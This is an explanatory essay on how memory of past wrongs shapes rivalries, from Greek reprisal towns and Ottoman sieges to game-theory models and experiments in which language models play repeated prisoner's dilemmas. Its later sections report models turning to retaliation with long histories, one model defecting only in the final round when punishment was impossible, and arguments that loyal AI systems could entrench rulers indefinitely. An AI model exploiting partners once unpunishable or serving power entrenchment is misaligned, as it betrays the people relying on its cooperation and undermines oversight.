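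The timing of the survey matters because Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014. The annexation affected all the families, so it can't alone explain why some were more hostile than others, but it may have made old losses matter more. People also have new wrongs to resent, since Russia is again holding returnees and their descendants as political prisoners, according to Euromaidan Press.

*Memory of Forced Displacements in the Discourse and Coping Strategies* describes how Crimean Tatars after 2014 cited past displacements, including the deportation, to argue both for leaving Crimea and for staying.

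### Grievances that go quiet and come back

German troops in occupied Greece often responded to partisan attacks by killing civilians. In December 1943 they killed 693 people at Kalavryta after resistance fighters executed 78 German prisoners. Greece and Germany later became allies and partners in the European Union. After the Greek debt crisis began in 2009, Germany demanded harsh spending cuts in return for a bailout.

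Fouka and Voth (2022), in *Collective Remembrance and Private Choice*, asked whether the wartime killings affected how Greeks reacted to tension with Germany. They identified 400 towns that had suffered German reprisals and tracked monthly new car registrations in 51 prefectures from 2008 to 2014. They measured the tension by the share of articles about it in a leading Greek newspaper.

Before the crisis, German makes had about 26% of the market, and a higher share in prefectures with reprisals than in those without. When the quarrel was at its worst, their share fell by 4 percentage points more in a prefecture with average exposure to reprisals than in one with none. In the worst-hit prefecture, where more than 30% of towns had suffered, the share fell by 17 points more than in one with none.

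The result held when Fouka and Voth left out luxury cars, which makes it less likely that people in reprisal towns were simply too poor to buy German cars. In their survey of 928 people, residents of these towns were also less likely to name a German car as their ideal one. After the crisis, the parties most critical of Germany gained up to 3 points more in places that had suffered reprisals than in places that hadn't, though the two groups had voted alike before it.

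Public commemoration seems to have preserved the memory. Since the early 1990s, the Greek government has given some places the honorary title of martyr town. The committee that awards it tended to approve towns with at least half their buildings destroyed, so towns just above that cutoff were much more likely to get the title than towns just below it that had suffered nearly as much. Fouka and Voth used this cutoff to separate the effect of the title from that of the destruction. People in prefectures with more martyr towns turned against German cars more sharply. The effect was about as large where towns had a memorial but no title.

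Voting did not change in reprisal towns that had neither a title nor a memorial. Newcomers to martyr towns disliked German cars and blamed Germany much as the locals did, so a town can apparently pass on a grievance to people whose families did not suffer there. The evidence is weaker for memorials than for titles, because towns that chose to build memorials may already have been more resentful.

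In Austria, a grievance came back after more than three centuries. Ottoman armies besieged Vienna in 1529 and 1683 and pillaged nearby villages. In 2005 the far-right Freedom Party, under a new leader, began to campaign against Turks and Muslims and to warn of a third siege. Ochsner and Roesel (2024) found in *Activated History* that support for the party then rose most in the places those armies had attacked.

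*Mobilizing history* (2020) gives figures from an earlier version of the research. Roesel and Ochsner found records of pillage in 341 of 690 municipalities in eastern Austria and compared them with the rest over 20 national elections. Before 2005, the pillage made no difference to the party's vote. Afterwards, the party's share rose by 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points more in pillaged municipalities. In 1999, 14% of people in pillaged places and 15% elsewhere said they would not want Muslim neighbours. By 2008, the figures were 32% and 20%.

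Pillaged places might have differed in other ways, so Roesel and Ochsner also compared municipalities on opposite banks of the Danube west of Vienna, where the river had stopped many of the raiders. This gave a larger effect, of 2.0 to 2.7 points. A rival right-wing party that did not campaign against Muslims gained nothing extra in pillaged places, so the campaign seems to have mattered. In the American Economic Association's *The political power of historical narratives* (2024), Ochsner estimates that one in seven of the Freedom Party's voters in those places supported it only because the campaign drew on local history.

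No Austrian voter in 2005 had known a victim of the sieges, or known anyone who had. The grievance had become dormant as generations passed, but local chronicles, place names and coats of arms had preserved the story, so a politician could still use it.

These studies measure votes, opinions and car sales, and none shows that an inherited grievance caused a war. Researchers are also more likely to study grievances that return than ones that disappear, so nobody knows how common it is for them to return. But the cases do show that a wrong can still matter after its victims die. They also suggest that rivals can have good relations for decades while a full record of the wrong survives, as long as nothing gives people a reason to act on it.

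### Forgetting what a war cost

As generations pass, rivals also lose the people who know what a war is like. In the example with a prize of 100 and even odds, suppose those who fought the last war expect each side to lose 20 in another. They will accept any share of at least 30, so both sides will accept a division of 60 and 40. If their grandchildren expect to lose only 5, they will value war at 45, and the side with 40 would rather fight. The settlement fails even though neither side has grown stronger. If the grandchildren have underestimated the losses, both sides will regret the war.

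The historian Arnold Toynbee thought that great wars came in a cycle, because a generation that knew the last one only by hearsay was readier to begin another. The evidence for a regular cycle is poor. *Statistics of Deadly Quarrels* (American Scientist, 2002) describes a list compiled by the British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson that includes 315 wars between about 1820 and 1950. The number of wars that began each year closely matched a Poisson distribution, the pattern that results when an event is equally likely to happen on any day. Richardson found no clear trend, only a slight hint that one war makes another more likely.

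Richardson's result is evidence against a worldwide cycle of war, but it is much weaker evidence about any two rivals. If every pair of states had its own cycle and the cycles started at different times, the wars could still look random when counted together.

The political scientists Michael Horowitz and Allan Stam found that leaders who had served in the armed forces without seeing combat were among the most likely to start military disputes. Combat may therefore teach caution, although people who survive it and then enter politics could be unusual in other ways. It doesn't teach everyone caution, since Hitler fought in the First World War and started the Second less than 21 years after the First ended.

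A population can therefore lose its grievance, which makes war less likely, at the same time as it loses its fear of war, which makes war more likely. Nobody has measured which usually fades faster. The studies of Greece and Austria suggest that monuments and schools can preserve a grievance among people who never experienced the wrong. Monuments and schools may preserve the fear of war less well, but this is a guess.

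### France and Germany

France and Germany are the usual example of old enemies who made a lasting peace, and their reconciliation came too soon for generational replacement to explain it. In May 1950, five years after the war, the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed putting both countries' coal and steel under a common authority. Konrad Adenauer and Charles de Gaulle signed a treaty of friendship in January 1963 that committed their governments to regular meetings and set up youth exchanges.

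Adenauer and de Gaulle had both lived through the two world wars. Adenauer, born in 1876, became mayor of Cologne during the first. De Gaulle was wounded in it and captured near Verdun in 1916, and he led the Free French in the second. He had not always favoured reconciliation, and at the end of the second war he wanted to separate the Rhineland from Germany and prevent Germany from having a strong central government again. He had the same memories and belonged to the same generation in 1963, so something else must explain why his policy had changed since 1945.

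Changed circumstances probably explain much of the reconciliation between France and West Germany. The Soviet Union now threatened both countries, American governments pressed them to work together, and Germany was divided and less dangerous to France. West Germany also had a new constitution, which fits Saunders's finding that rivalries end when governing institutions change. Leader turnover helped too. Nobody could plausibly blame Adenauer for Hitler's war, since the Nazis had dismissed him in 1933 and imprisoned him in 1944. De Gaulle's record, like Gómez's in Colombia, protected him from the charge of being soft on an old enemy.

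France and West Germany revised a disputed settlement while people who remembered the war were still in charge. After 1945 France detached the Saar, a coal-mining region, from Germany. In October 1955 the Saar's voters rejected a plan to give it a special European status, and France let it join West Germany at the start of 1957. Adenauer was chancellor throughout, although France changed governments several times.

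The earlier peace between France and Germany fits the generational account even less well. It lasted 43 years after Germany took Alsace and part of Lorraine in 1871, and by 1914 most French people were too young to remember the loss. War still came, mainly because of a crisis in the Balkans and the two countries' alliances. The French wish to recover the provinces had faded and didn't start the war, but recovering them became a French war aim once the fighting began. This looks like the Greek and Austrian pattern, in which a dormant grievance becomes useful again.

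Generational replacement may still have helped the later reconciliation last. School exchanges and town partnerships reached millions of people who had no wartime memories to overcome. But these contacts began after an older generation, which still remembered the war, had decided to reconcile.

### Agreeing not to use the past

Some peacemakers have made forgetting a term of the settlement rather than waiting for people to forget. They couldn't erase memories, so they limited how people could use them.

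Athens ended a civil war in 403 BC with an amnesty. After the city lost the Peloponnesian War to Sparta, a group of oligarchs known as the Thirty took power and killed about 1,500 people. Democratic exiles fought their way back, and a Spartan king helped the two sides agree on the amnesty. Citizens swore not to *mnesikakein*, which means roughly to recall wrongs against someone. In practice, the oath stopped them from taking revenge or going to court over what others had done under the oligarchy.

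The amnesty excluded the Thirty and a few other officials unless they submitted to a public examination of their conduct, and it allowed homicide charges against anyone who had killed with his own hands. Supporters of the oligarchy who didn't trust the amnesty could move to the nearby town of Eleusis and govern themselves there.

Athens enforced the amnesty harshly at first. According to the *Constitution of the Athenians*, attributed to Aristotle, a politician named Archinus had the council execute a returned exile without trial for stirring up old grievances. Archinus also introduced a legal plea that let a defendant block a lawsuit on the grounds that it broke the amnesty, and whichever side lost the argument had to pay a penalty.

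The amnesty ended most punishment for what men had done under the oligarchy of the Thirty, but speakers still cited that conduct as evidence of character when they argued about whether a man was fit for office. About two years later, the democrats broke the spirit of the agreement by killing the commanders from Eleusis who had come to negotiate. They then made peace with the rest and reunited the two communities. Athens had no further civil war on this scale before Macedon imposed a new government on it in 322 BC.

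Henry IV of France used similar terms in the Edict of Nantes of 1598, which ended 36 years of intermittent war between Catholics and Protestants. Its first article declared that the memory of the troubles should remain "extinguished and put to sleep", and barred prosecutors and private individuals from bringing cases over them. The second forbade the king's subjects to insult or provoke one another over the past. The edict still allowed prosecution for certain atrocities, such as rape or murder by ambush outside the ordinary fighting.

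Such words did not keep the peace by themselves. An edict of 1570 contained much the same clause, but two years later Catholics massacred thousands of Protestants in Paris and other cities. The edict of 1598 gave Protestants more protection, including garrisons in many towns and special courts with judges of both religions. Even so, Protestants and the crown fought again in the 1620s. Henry had called his edict perpetual and irrevocable, but his grandson Louis XIV revoked it in 1685.

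The Peace of Westphalia of 1648 ended the Thirty Years' War, which many states had fought in the Holy Roman Empire in central Europe. Its treaties declared a perpetual oblivion and amnesty for everything the parties had said, written or done since the troubles began. Nobody could use an old injury as a reason for a hostile act, or claim compensation for damage and expenses.

The clause came with a property rule that settled most disputes over church lands according to who had held them on 1 January 1624, so the parties did not have to agree about who had first wronged whom. The Habsburg emperor kept an exception for his own hereditary lands. Subjects there who had fought against him were pardoned, but those who had lost their estates before joining Sweden or France did not get them back. The treaty therefore left many Bohemian exiles no legal means to pursue their grievance.

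Oblivion clauses can stop punishments and bar claims as soon as they take effect, without waiting for anyone to die, but they can't remove a felt grievance or oblige a government to trust a rival who has cheated before. They also need a court or a balance of power to enforce them, as the failure of the French edict of 1570 suggests. Because they don't depend on anyone forgetting, rivals with perfect records, including AI agents, could in principle agree to them too.

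## How much memory helps rivals cooperate

Those who declared the amnesties of Athens, France and Westphalia saw the memory of past wrongs as a danger to peace. But memory can also protect peace, because people who remember how a quarrel began may realise that it was a mistake. Researchers have studied both effects in mathematical models, an experiment with students and games between AI systems. The results conflict, and they depend largely on what the players remember and how they use it.

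### How a misread act starts a conflict

*Cycles of Conflict* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2014) models a conflict spiral, a run of hostile acts in which each side responds to the other. Two groups take turns to act, each time through a new person who knows nothing about the past except how the other group's last act looked. That person responds to the act and then makes a fresh move, which the other group's next representative will respond to.

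Each group is either normal or bad, and its type never changes. A bad group is always hostile, while a normal group prefers to match what the other side does. A hostile act always looks hostile, but a peaceful act also looks hostile with probability π, either because the other side misreads it or because a few extremists spoil it.

Suppose each group gets 3 if both are peaceful and 1 if both are hostile. If only one is hostile, it gets 2 and the peaceful group gets 0. A normal group has no reason to attack a peaceful one, since 3 is more than 2, but it would rather fight back than stay peaceful when attacked, since 1 is more than 0. Suppose also that each group initially thinks there is a 20% chance the other is bad.

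A newcomer who sees a hostile act can't be sure whether it came from a bad group or from a normal group whose act was misread. If only one act so far could have been misread, and the chance of misreading it (π) is 0.05, the first explanation has probability 0.2 and the second 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. The chance that the other group is bad is therefore 0.2/0.24, or 83%.

The longer the two groups have been dealing with each other, the more chances there have been for a mistake. One mistake is enough to start a spiral, because normal groups answer hostility with hostility. After *t* periods the chance that no mistake has happened is (1 − π)ᵗ. If μ₀ is the initial belief that the other group is bad, a newcomer who sees hostility in period *t* should believe this with probability

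μ(*t*) = μ₀ / [μ₀ + (1 − μ₀)(1 − (1 − π)ᵗ)].

A hostile move brings the newcomer 1 for certain, because the other side will answer in kind. A peaceful move brings 3 if the other group is normal and reads the act correctly, and 0 otherwise, for an average of 3(1 − μ)(1 − π). The peaceful move is therefore better on average when μ is below 1 − 1/[3(1 − π)], which is 64.9% when π is 0.05. With other payoffs, the 1/3 in this formula becomes the loss a side avoids by answering hostility in kind (here 1 − 0), divided by what it gains when the other side returns its peaceful move (here 3 − 0).

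| Period | Belief that the other group is bad if π = 0.05 | Belief if π = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.3% | 96.2% |
| 2 | 71.9% | 92.6% |
| 3 | 63.7% | 89.4% |
| 13 | – | 67.1% |
| 14 | – | 65.6% |
| Threshold for trying peace | 64.9% | 66.3% |

When π is 0.05, the belief first drops below the threshold in period 3. A normal newcomer then acts peacefully even after seeing hostility. The other group can work this out, so its next representative is in the same position as the one who acted in period 1, and the count starts again. Cooperation therefore restarts in periods 3, 6, 9 and so on. When π is 0.01, it restarts only in periods 14, 28 and 42.

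No spiral between normal groups can last forever in this model. If it did, everybody would eventually see hostility whether the other group was bad or not, so hostility would no longer be evidence that the group was bad. The believed chance that it was bad would fall back towards the original 20%, and at 20% a normal group would rather try peace.

### Why rarer mistakes can mean longer conflicts

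When mistakes are rare, a hostile act is stronger evidence of bad intentions, so suspicion takes longer to wear off. In this example, the average conflict between normal groups lasts about 2.1 periods when π is 0.05 and 7.7 when it is 0.01. Mistakes are five times rarer in the second case, but the share of time the groups spend in conflict falls only from 9.7% to 7.2%.

Even if mistakes were almost impossible, the groups would still spend about 6% of their time in conflict. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that some conflict remains unless the groups' initial suspicion of each other also disappears. Better communication would therefore help such rivals less than one might expect.

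Reducing mistakes lengthens conflicts when π falls enough to delay the restart of cooperation. With a smaller drop, such as from 0.06 to 0.05, cooperation still restarts every three periods, and the average conflict becomes very slightly shorter.

The result doesn't depend on the fixed timetable, which looks artificial. In another version of the model, nobody knows what period it is, and a normal newcomer who sees hostility tries peace at random. With these payoffs, each such newcomer tries peace with a probability of about 34% when π is 0.05 and 7% when π is 0.01. In both cases, the groups spend between 12% and 14% of their time in conflict.

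Acemoglu and Wolitzky give Colombia's 1957 pact as an example of a conflict spiral that ended. They cite the political scientist Jonathan Hartlyn, who thought that party leaders had learned from earlier failed talks and from their horror at the violence. But those leaders were learning from events they remembered, whereas in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model peace returns because the actors know so little.

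The model also leaves out greed. A normal group has nothing to gain by attacking a peaceful neighbour, so only fear keeps the groups fighting. If a group did gain from attacking, as in the prisoner's dilemma, these short-lived actors would always be hostile. The model therefore suits rivals who fear each other better than rivals under a settlement who still want more than they have. Its actors also don't act long enough to build a reputation, so they lack the reason to bluff that newcomers have in the turnover trap.

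### What a complete record would change

Spirals continue in this model because nobody knows who started them. With full memory, a group could see that its own peaceful act had looked hostile and that the other side's first hostile act was a reply. It would realise that the hostility was not evidence of bad intentions, and its belief that the other group was bad would return to 20% or less. It would then try peace at once, instead of waiting for period 3 or 14, and stop the spiral.

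Bad groups never look peaceful in the model, so a group that saw the other behave peacefully even once, and never forgot it, would know for good that the other was normal. Real rivals can't be this confident, because the other side can fake good behaviour or change its mind. But the model still counts against the idea that forgetting helps rivals, because in it forgetting destroys the evidence that the other side is normal.

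A longer but still incomplete memory does not prevent spirals. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that spirals still start and end even if each newcomer can see the last ten acts, or any other fixed number. The same holds if groups always remember their most recent grievances, however old, but forget earlier ones. For example, a people may remember a massacre for centuries without knowing how the fighting began.

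Two complete records may also disagree. If group A made a peaceful move and group B saw an attack, each will have an accurate record of its own experience, but B's will show that A struck first. In the model, once A realises what happened, it can make another peaceful move, which B will probably read correctly. A misreading at the very first contact is harder to resolve. A has then never seen B behave peacefully, so it would need to see B's records to be sure that B had not been hostile from the start.

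### When distrust accumulates

Rohner, Thoenig and Zilibotti (2012), in *War Signals*, reach a different result by letting each generation inherit the beliefs of the one before. Two groups trade with each other in peacetime, and group A can start a war in any period. Group B does not know whether A is "civic", meaning its members tend to cooperate when they trade, or "uncivic". Uncivic groups normally attack, while civic groups normally keep the peace if there is enough trade to make it worthwhile. Accidents sometimes cause war or peace whether or not A is civic.

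Everyone remembers the whole history of war and peace, and B updates its opinion of A after each period. Suppose a civic group goes to war only by accident, in 20% of periods, and an uncivic group goes to war in 80%, staying peaceful only by accident. Each war then divides the odds that A is civic by four, and each peaceful period multiplies them by four.

This works well until trust falls too low. B's members then stop cooperating with A's, trade stops, and even a civic group A has little to lose by attacking. Both types of A now behave the same way, so B learns nothing from what A does and attributes any peaceful period to chance. Rohner and colleagues call this a war trap, and in the basic model the groups never leave it.

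Suppose A is civic and two wars in a row would push B's trust below the critical level. The chance that the groups will ever fall into the trap is (0.2/0.8)², or about 6%. One accidental war raises that chance to 25%, while one peaceful period lowers it to below 2%. If the groups never fall into the trap, B becomes increasingly certain that A is civic, and war stays rare. If A is uncivic, the groups are certain to end up in the trap.

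Accumulated memory therefore leads to either lasting peace or a lasting war trap, while the forgetful groups in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model keep moving between conflict and cooperation. But the trap also depends on B remembering every war without seeing how well trade is going overall. If B could see that, it could work out what A was like.

Outsiders who impose peace do not help much in this model. If peacekeepers prevent a war, B has no reason to think better of A, because A didn't choose the peace. Policies that make trade more profitable work better because they give a civic group more reason to keep the peace.

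The war trap can end if a group's character can change. Rohner and colleagues mention the Vikings, whose Scandinavian descendants have a reputation for being peaceful. Suppose B thinks there is a 10% chance that A is civic, but also knows that in each generation an uncivic group has a 10% chance of becoming civic and a civic group has a 5% chance of becoming uncivic. Even with no new evidence, B's belief that A is civic rises to 18.5% after one generation, 26% after two and 32% after three. If trade resumes once that belief reaches 30%, the trap ends after three generations.

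Replacing a ruler can also change a side's character, which gives its rival a reason to discount old evidence. But if civic groups are rare in the long run, B's belief settles below the critical level and the two sides never escape the trap.

Some evidence fits the prediction that war makes further war more likely. Rohner and colleagues studied civil conflicts in 174 countries over five-year periods from 1949 to 2008. A country that had a conflict in one period was 36 percentage points more likely to have one in the next. The pattern also held when they compared each country with itself at other times, so it doesn't arise only because some countries are always more violent. But one long conflict can count more than once, as in the data of Beck and colleagues, so the figures include wars that continued from one period to the next.

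### Students who could see a few past rounds

Both models assume that people draw correct conclusions from what they remember. To test what people actually do, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, had 368 students in Beijing play 150 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in groups of eight. Each round paired students with a random, anonymous member of their group, so they could not keep track of partners on their own. The screen showed them how they and their current partner had played in their most recent meetings, from none to four depending on the session.

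When students could see no past meetings, cooperation fell from about 50% to about 10%. In every session where they could see at least one, it eventually rose above 50%. Cooperation was highest, at about 60%, when they could see two. This was significantly higher than with none or four, but the experiment does not firmly establish that two is better than one or three.

Seeing a longer history had two opposing effects. It made students less likely to betray a partner with a spotless record. In the model that Ma and colleagues fitted to the results, the chance of such a betrayal falls from 30% with one remembered meeting to 9% with two and under 1% with four. But students also gave bad memories more weight than good ones, and pairs who had only ever cheated each other found it harder to start cooperating when they could see more than one past meeting. The second remembered meeting adds most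 of the extra stability, so remembering more brings little benefit to offset the accumulating bad memories.

A memory of four meetings is still very short by the standards of rivalries between states. The students also switched partners every round, so the results apply better to dealings among many near-strangers than to two rivals who face each other constantly.

### Why a longer memory can help

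Other theoretical work finds that longer memory can increase cooperation. In *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe (2024) study a repeated game in which a player can give up an amount *c* so that the other player gains a larger amount *b*. They look for strategies that never cheat first and that leave the other player nothing to gain by cheating.

One family of these strategies counts how often the other player has cheated in the last *n* rounds. After *k* cheats, the player can cooperate with a probability of at most

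1 − (*k*/*n*)(*c*/*b*).

Suppose the cost is 1 and the benefit is 2. A player who remembers one round can cooperate at most half the time after the other player cheats. A player who remembers four rounds can cooperate 87.5% of the time after the other player cheats once, and has to drop to 50% only after four cheats in a row. A player with a longer memory can safely react more mildly to a single cheat, because they will still notice if the cheating continues.

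A victim with a longer memory also remembers the lapse for longer, which spreads the same average punishment over more rounds. Someone who cheats once gains 1. If the victim remembers one round, the cheat then has a 50% chance of missing a benefit of 2, an average loss of 1. If the victim remembers four rounds, the cheat has a 12.5% chance of missing that benefit in each of four rounds, and 4 × 0.125 × 2 is also 1.

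Glynatsi and colleagues simulated a population in which successful strategies spread and new ones appeared at random. Remembering two or three rounds increased cooperation only when players could also respond to the order of the other player's moves. Memory made little difference to players who only counted cheats, possibly because they couldn't distinguish a partner who had cheated three rounds ago and behaved well since from one who had cheated for the first time in the last round.

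The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Cooperation in Society* (2024) applies these results to workplaces and political partnerships. This goes well beyond the evidence, which comes from equations and simulations with memories of up to three rounds. *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* also finds systematically more cooperation with perfect memory, but memory there means recalling past payoffs, not who cheated whom.

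The students and the simulated players probably differ because they use what they remember differently. In the simulations, strategies that overreact to old offences do badly and die out. A two-hour experiment doesn't eliminate such strategies among people, who seem to arrive already sensitive to betrayal.

### Language models with long histories

Language models, the systems behind chatbots and most AI agents, retain nothing from one reply to the next unless someone supplies it as text. Researchers can therefore control exactly how much history a model has by choosing how many past rounds to include in that text.

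Early results suggested that these models were unforgiving. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. According to Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki's *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026), GPT-4 always defected after a single defection by its opponent. This strategy, called grim trigger, permanently ends cooperation after one misunderstanding. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) also describes trust as hard to restore after a betrayal, for both people and language models.

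Akata's games were short. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, ran much longer ones, of up to 500 rounds. They tested seven models in four games:

- the prisoner's dilemma
- a public goods game, in which players choose whether to pay into a fund that benefits everyone
- a trust game, in which players do well only if they rely on each other
- the traveller's dilemma, in which each player names a price and gains by slightly undercutting the other

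Each game involved two or three copies of the same model. Each copy was told to aim for a high long-run total and that another round would follow with about 99% probability. The history length ranged from 0 to 80 rounds.

Liu and colleagues found that the models mostly defected with no history, and that one or two rounds of history usually increased cooperation sharply. Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time with two rounds of history and 20.6% with 80. In the trust game, the cooperation rate of Google's Gemma-3-12B fell from 51.2% to 9.5%.

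The size of the decline varied widely. Mistral-7B's cooperation rate in the trust game fell only from 37.8% to 34.8%. Some results were also erratic. In the traveller's dilemma, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated 92.8% of the time with two rounds of history, 100% with ten and 12.6% with 80. Liu and colleagues ran each combination only three times, so individual figures are uncertain.

They count the other ten combinations as unaffected, meaning that cooperation was at least 95% at every history length. In their detailed results, nine meet that standard if we count only histories of two rounds or more. The closest to a tenth is Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in the trust game, where cooperation fell to 90.2% with a ten-round history but was back at 98.3% with 80 rounds. Five of the nine were in the prisoner's dilemma, where most models cooperated almost every time.

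A longer history could leave a model's cooperation unchanged in one game and sharply reduce it in another, so it makes little sense to describe a model as forgiving or unforgiving in general. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated nearly perfectly in three games, but in the trust game its cooperation rate fell from 50.8% with two rounds of history to 6.9% with 80. GPT-OSS-120B cooperated 100% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma at every history length above zero, but its rate in the public goods game dropped from 75.4% to 4.0%.

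### Why the models stopped cooperating

A long history makes the prompt long, and language models can handle long prompts badly. To check whether prompt length caused the drop in cooperation, Liu and colleagues kept the trust game's history at 80 rounds but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds in which everyone had cooperated. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested. The more real rounds they left in, the smaller the recovery.

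The replaced-history test shows that the content of the history matters more than its length, but it doesn't show that the models were bearing grudges. A player who sees 78 rounds of cooperation, or dozens of defections, has good reason to expect more of the same. Language models also tend to continue whatever pattern is in their input. Liu and colleagues suggest that a chance defection provokes a defensive reply, and that both moves then stay in the text for many rounds and make further defections more likely.

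The models' written reasoning supports this less emotional explanation. They used words such as "betray" and "risk" about as often with a long history as with a short one, so their writing had not become more hostile. But with a long history they wrote less about trust and shared benefit, and in GPT-OSS-20B such language fell by 57%.

Another test paired copies of a model that could see two past rounds with copies that could see 80. In the trust game, the long-memory copy of Llama-4-Scout cooperated 28 percentage points less than its short-memory partner. Both were playing in the same game, so general hostility there can't explain the gap. In a three-player public goods game, a single long-memory copy could reduce the whole group's earnings.

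Models often cooperated less when they wrote out their reasoning before deciding. In the trust game with 80 rounds of history, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time when it gave only its decision, but 6.9% of the time when it reasoned first. Liu and colleagues think that reasoning gives a model more room to list past defections and justify retaliation. But in the same game with the same history length, Gemma-3-12B earned more when it reasoned first.

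Finally, Liu and colleagues tried to train the problem away. They took Mistral-7B, whose cooperation had declined in all four games, and fine-tuned it, which means training it further on a small set of examples. The examples were pieces of reasoning from the public goods game that looked ahead to long-term benefits. With 80 rounds of history, cooperation then rose as follows:

| Game | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
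|---|---|---|
| Public goods game | 50.3% | 99.9% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85.3% | 100.0% |
| Trust game | 34.8% | 100.0% |
| Traveller's dilemma | 16.6% | 95.9% |

The fine-tuning worked in three games that the examples did not cover, so the model had learned something more general than the right answer to one game. Liu and colleagues believe that it learned to look ahead. However, 98% of the examples ended in a decision to cooperate, so it may just have learned to always cooperate. That would work well with copies of itself, but anyone else could easily exploit it. A better test would be whether the trained model still punishes a partner who keeps cheating.

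If looking ahead protects cooperation, a long-lived agent could keep a complete record and still live peacefully with a rival. But if the protection comes from ignoring the record, the agent gives up the deterrent that punishment provides.

### How far the results apply to other models

Hishiki and colleagues found an even steeper decline among 100 copies of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which could move around a simulated two-dimensional space and play the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. Average cooperation fell from 89.9% with no history to 7.8% when the copies could see their last three rounds with each neighbour.

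The copies' different personalities are part of the explanation. Hishiki and colleagues gave each copy random scores for traits such as agreeableness and neuroticism. Without these scores, cooperation was 96.2% with no history and still 50.9% with three rounds of history. Apparently, a few suspicious individuals can spread distrust through a population that remembers what they did.

Copies with no history cooperated readily in Hishiki's simulation but mostly defected in the experiments of Liu and colleagues. One likely reason is that Hishiki's copies could always see whether their neighbours were currently cooperating, and could move away from those who were not. The simulation also began with about half of the copies defecting at random, so copies with a memory started with a record of defections that no copy had chosen.

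These experiments are weak evidence about the most capable AI agents. Liu and colleagues used open models, most of them small, and Gemini 2.0 Flash is old by the standards of late 2026. In both studies the players were copies of one model, whereas real rivals would probably differ in their abilities and aims. Players chose from a few fixed moves each round and could not explain an apparent betrayal, offer compensation or agree on new terms, all of which human rivals do.

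Tests on a wider range of models show that cooperation depends heavily on the model. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games. In ten-round prisoner's dilemmas where every model could see the full history of the game, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

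A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size or reasoning ability. Cooperation also changed between versions. Among OpenAI's smaller models, it fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. An organisation that upgraded its agent could therefore give its rivals a very different opponent, even if the new version inherited all the old one's records.

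Some models also cooperated only while the other side could punish them. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round but never in the tenth and last, when nobody could retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in that round. Affonso did not vary the history length, so these results can't show whether 80 rounds of memory would reduce cooperation in the newer models as it did in the smaller ones.

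## Whether AI agents are long-lived, stable and unforgetting

The fourth premise of the argument about rulers' deaths concerns AI agents that last indefinitely, keep the same goals and forget nothing. An agent could have one of these properties without the others, for example by running for decades with poor records. The agents that companies sold in late 2026 had none of the three in full, partly for commercial reasons that could change.

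### How long an agent lasts

A long-lived agent keeps operating from one task to the next, with no set end. *Artificial Id* (2026) distinguishes this persistent operation from a single long task, on which an agent may work for days and then stop. In persistent operation, some of the agent's internal state survives and influences later tasks.

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the case that advanced AI could outlast any ruler. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Past regimes were unstable partly because their leaders died and the successors had different views. An AGI would not age, and if its owners kept copies in many places, no accident or assassin could destroy it. Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution run by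 such systems could pursue a goal for at least millions of years if no outside power stopped it.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill calls death a "natural brake" on entrenched values and power. He imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training a close imitation of himself, and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. If Weathersby is right that Stalin was much of the reason the Korean War continued, such a copy would probably have kept it going after he died in March 1953.

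Death may be a weaker check on dictators than the Stalin example suggests. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Most would still lose office in other ways, but AI could remove some of those too. A coup usually needs soldiers and officials who are willing to desert the regime, and loyal AI systems in those roles would not desert.

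The models of 2026 have much shorter careers. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the earliest date on which the company may retire each Claude model, which seems to be one year after launch. For OpenAI's models, launch dates come from OpenAI's *Changelog* and an independent tracker, endoflife.date. Together they give this schedule for three series of models:

| Series | Versions launched in 2026 | Average gap |
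|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 4.6 (5 February), 4.7 (16 April), 4.8 (28 May), 5 (24 July), 5.5 (22 September) | 8 weeks |
| Claude Fable | 5 (9 June), 5.1 (1 September), 5.2 (9 November) | 11 weeks |
| GPT Sol | 5.6 (9 July), 6 (22 September), 6.1 (29 September), 6.2 (17 November) | 6 weeks |

GPT-6 Sol was the newest model in its series for one week.

Customers can usually keep using a model for a year or so, even if a newer version comes out in that time. The five Claude models from 2025 that Anthropic retired in 2026 had been available for 12 to 14 months, about half as long as the median ruler in the Archigos data stayed in office. OpenAI's GPT-4 was available for 43 months, unusually long for a model but still less than the average ruler's 50. Models can disappear from consumer products sooner. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from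 ChatGPT in March 2026, four months after its launch, although software developers could still use it.

A model's shutdown date is also public in advance. OpenAI announced on 11 June 2026 that GPT-5 would shut down on 11 December, giving six months' notice that Empress Elizabeth's rivals did not have of her death.

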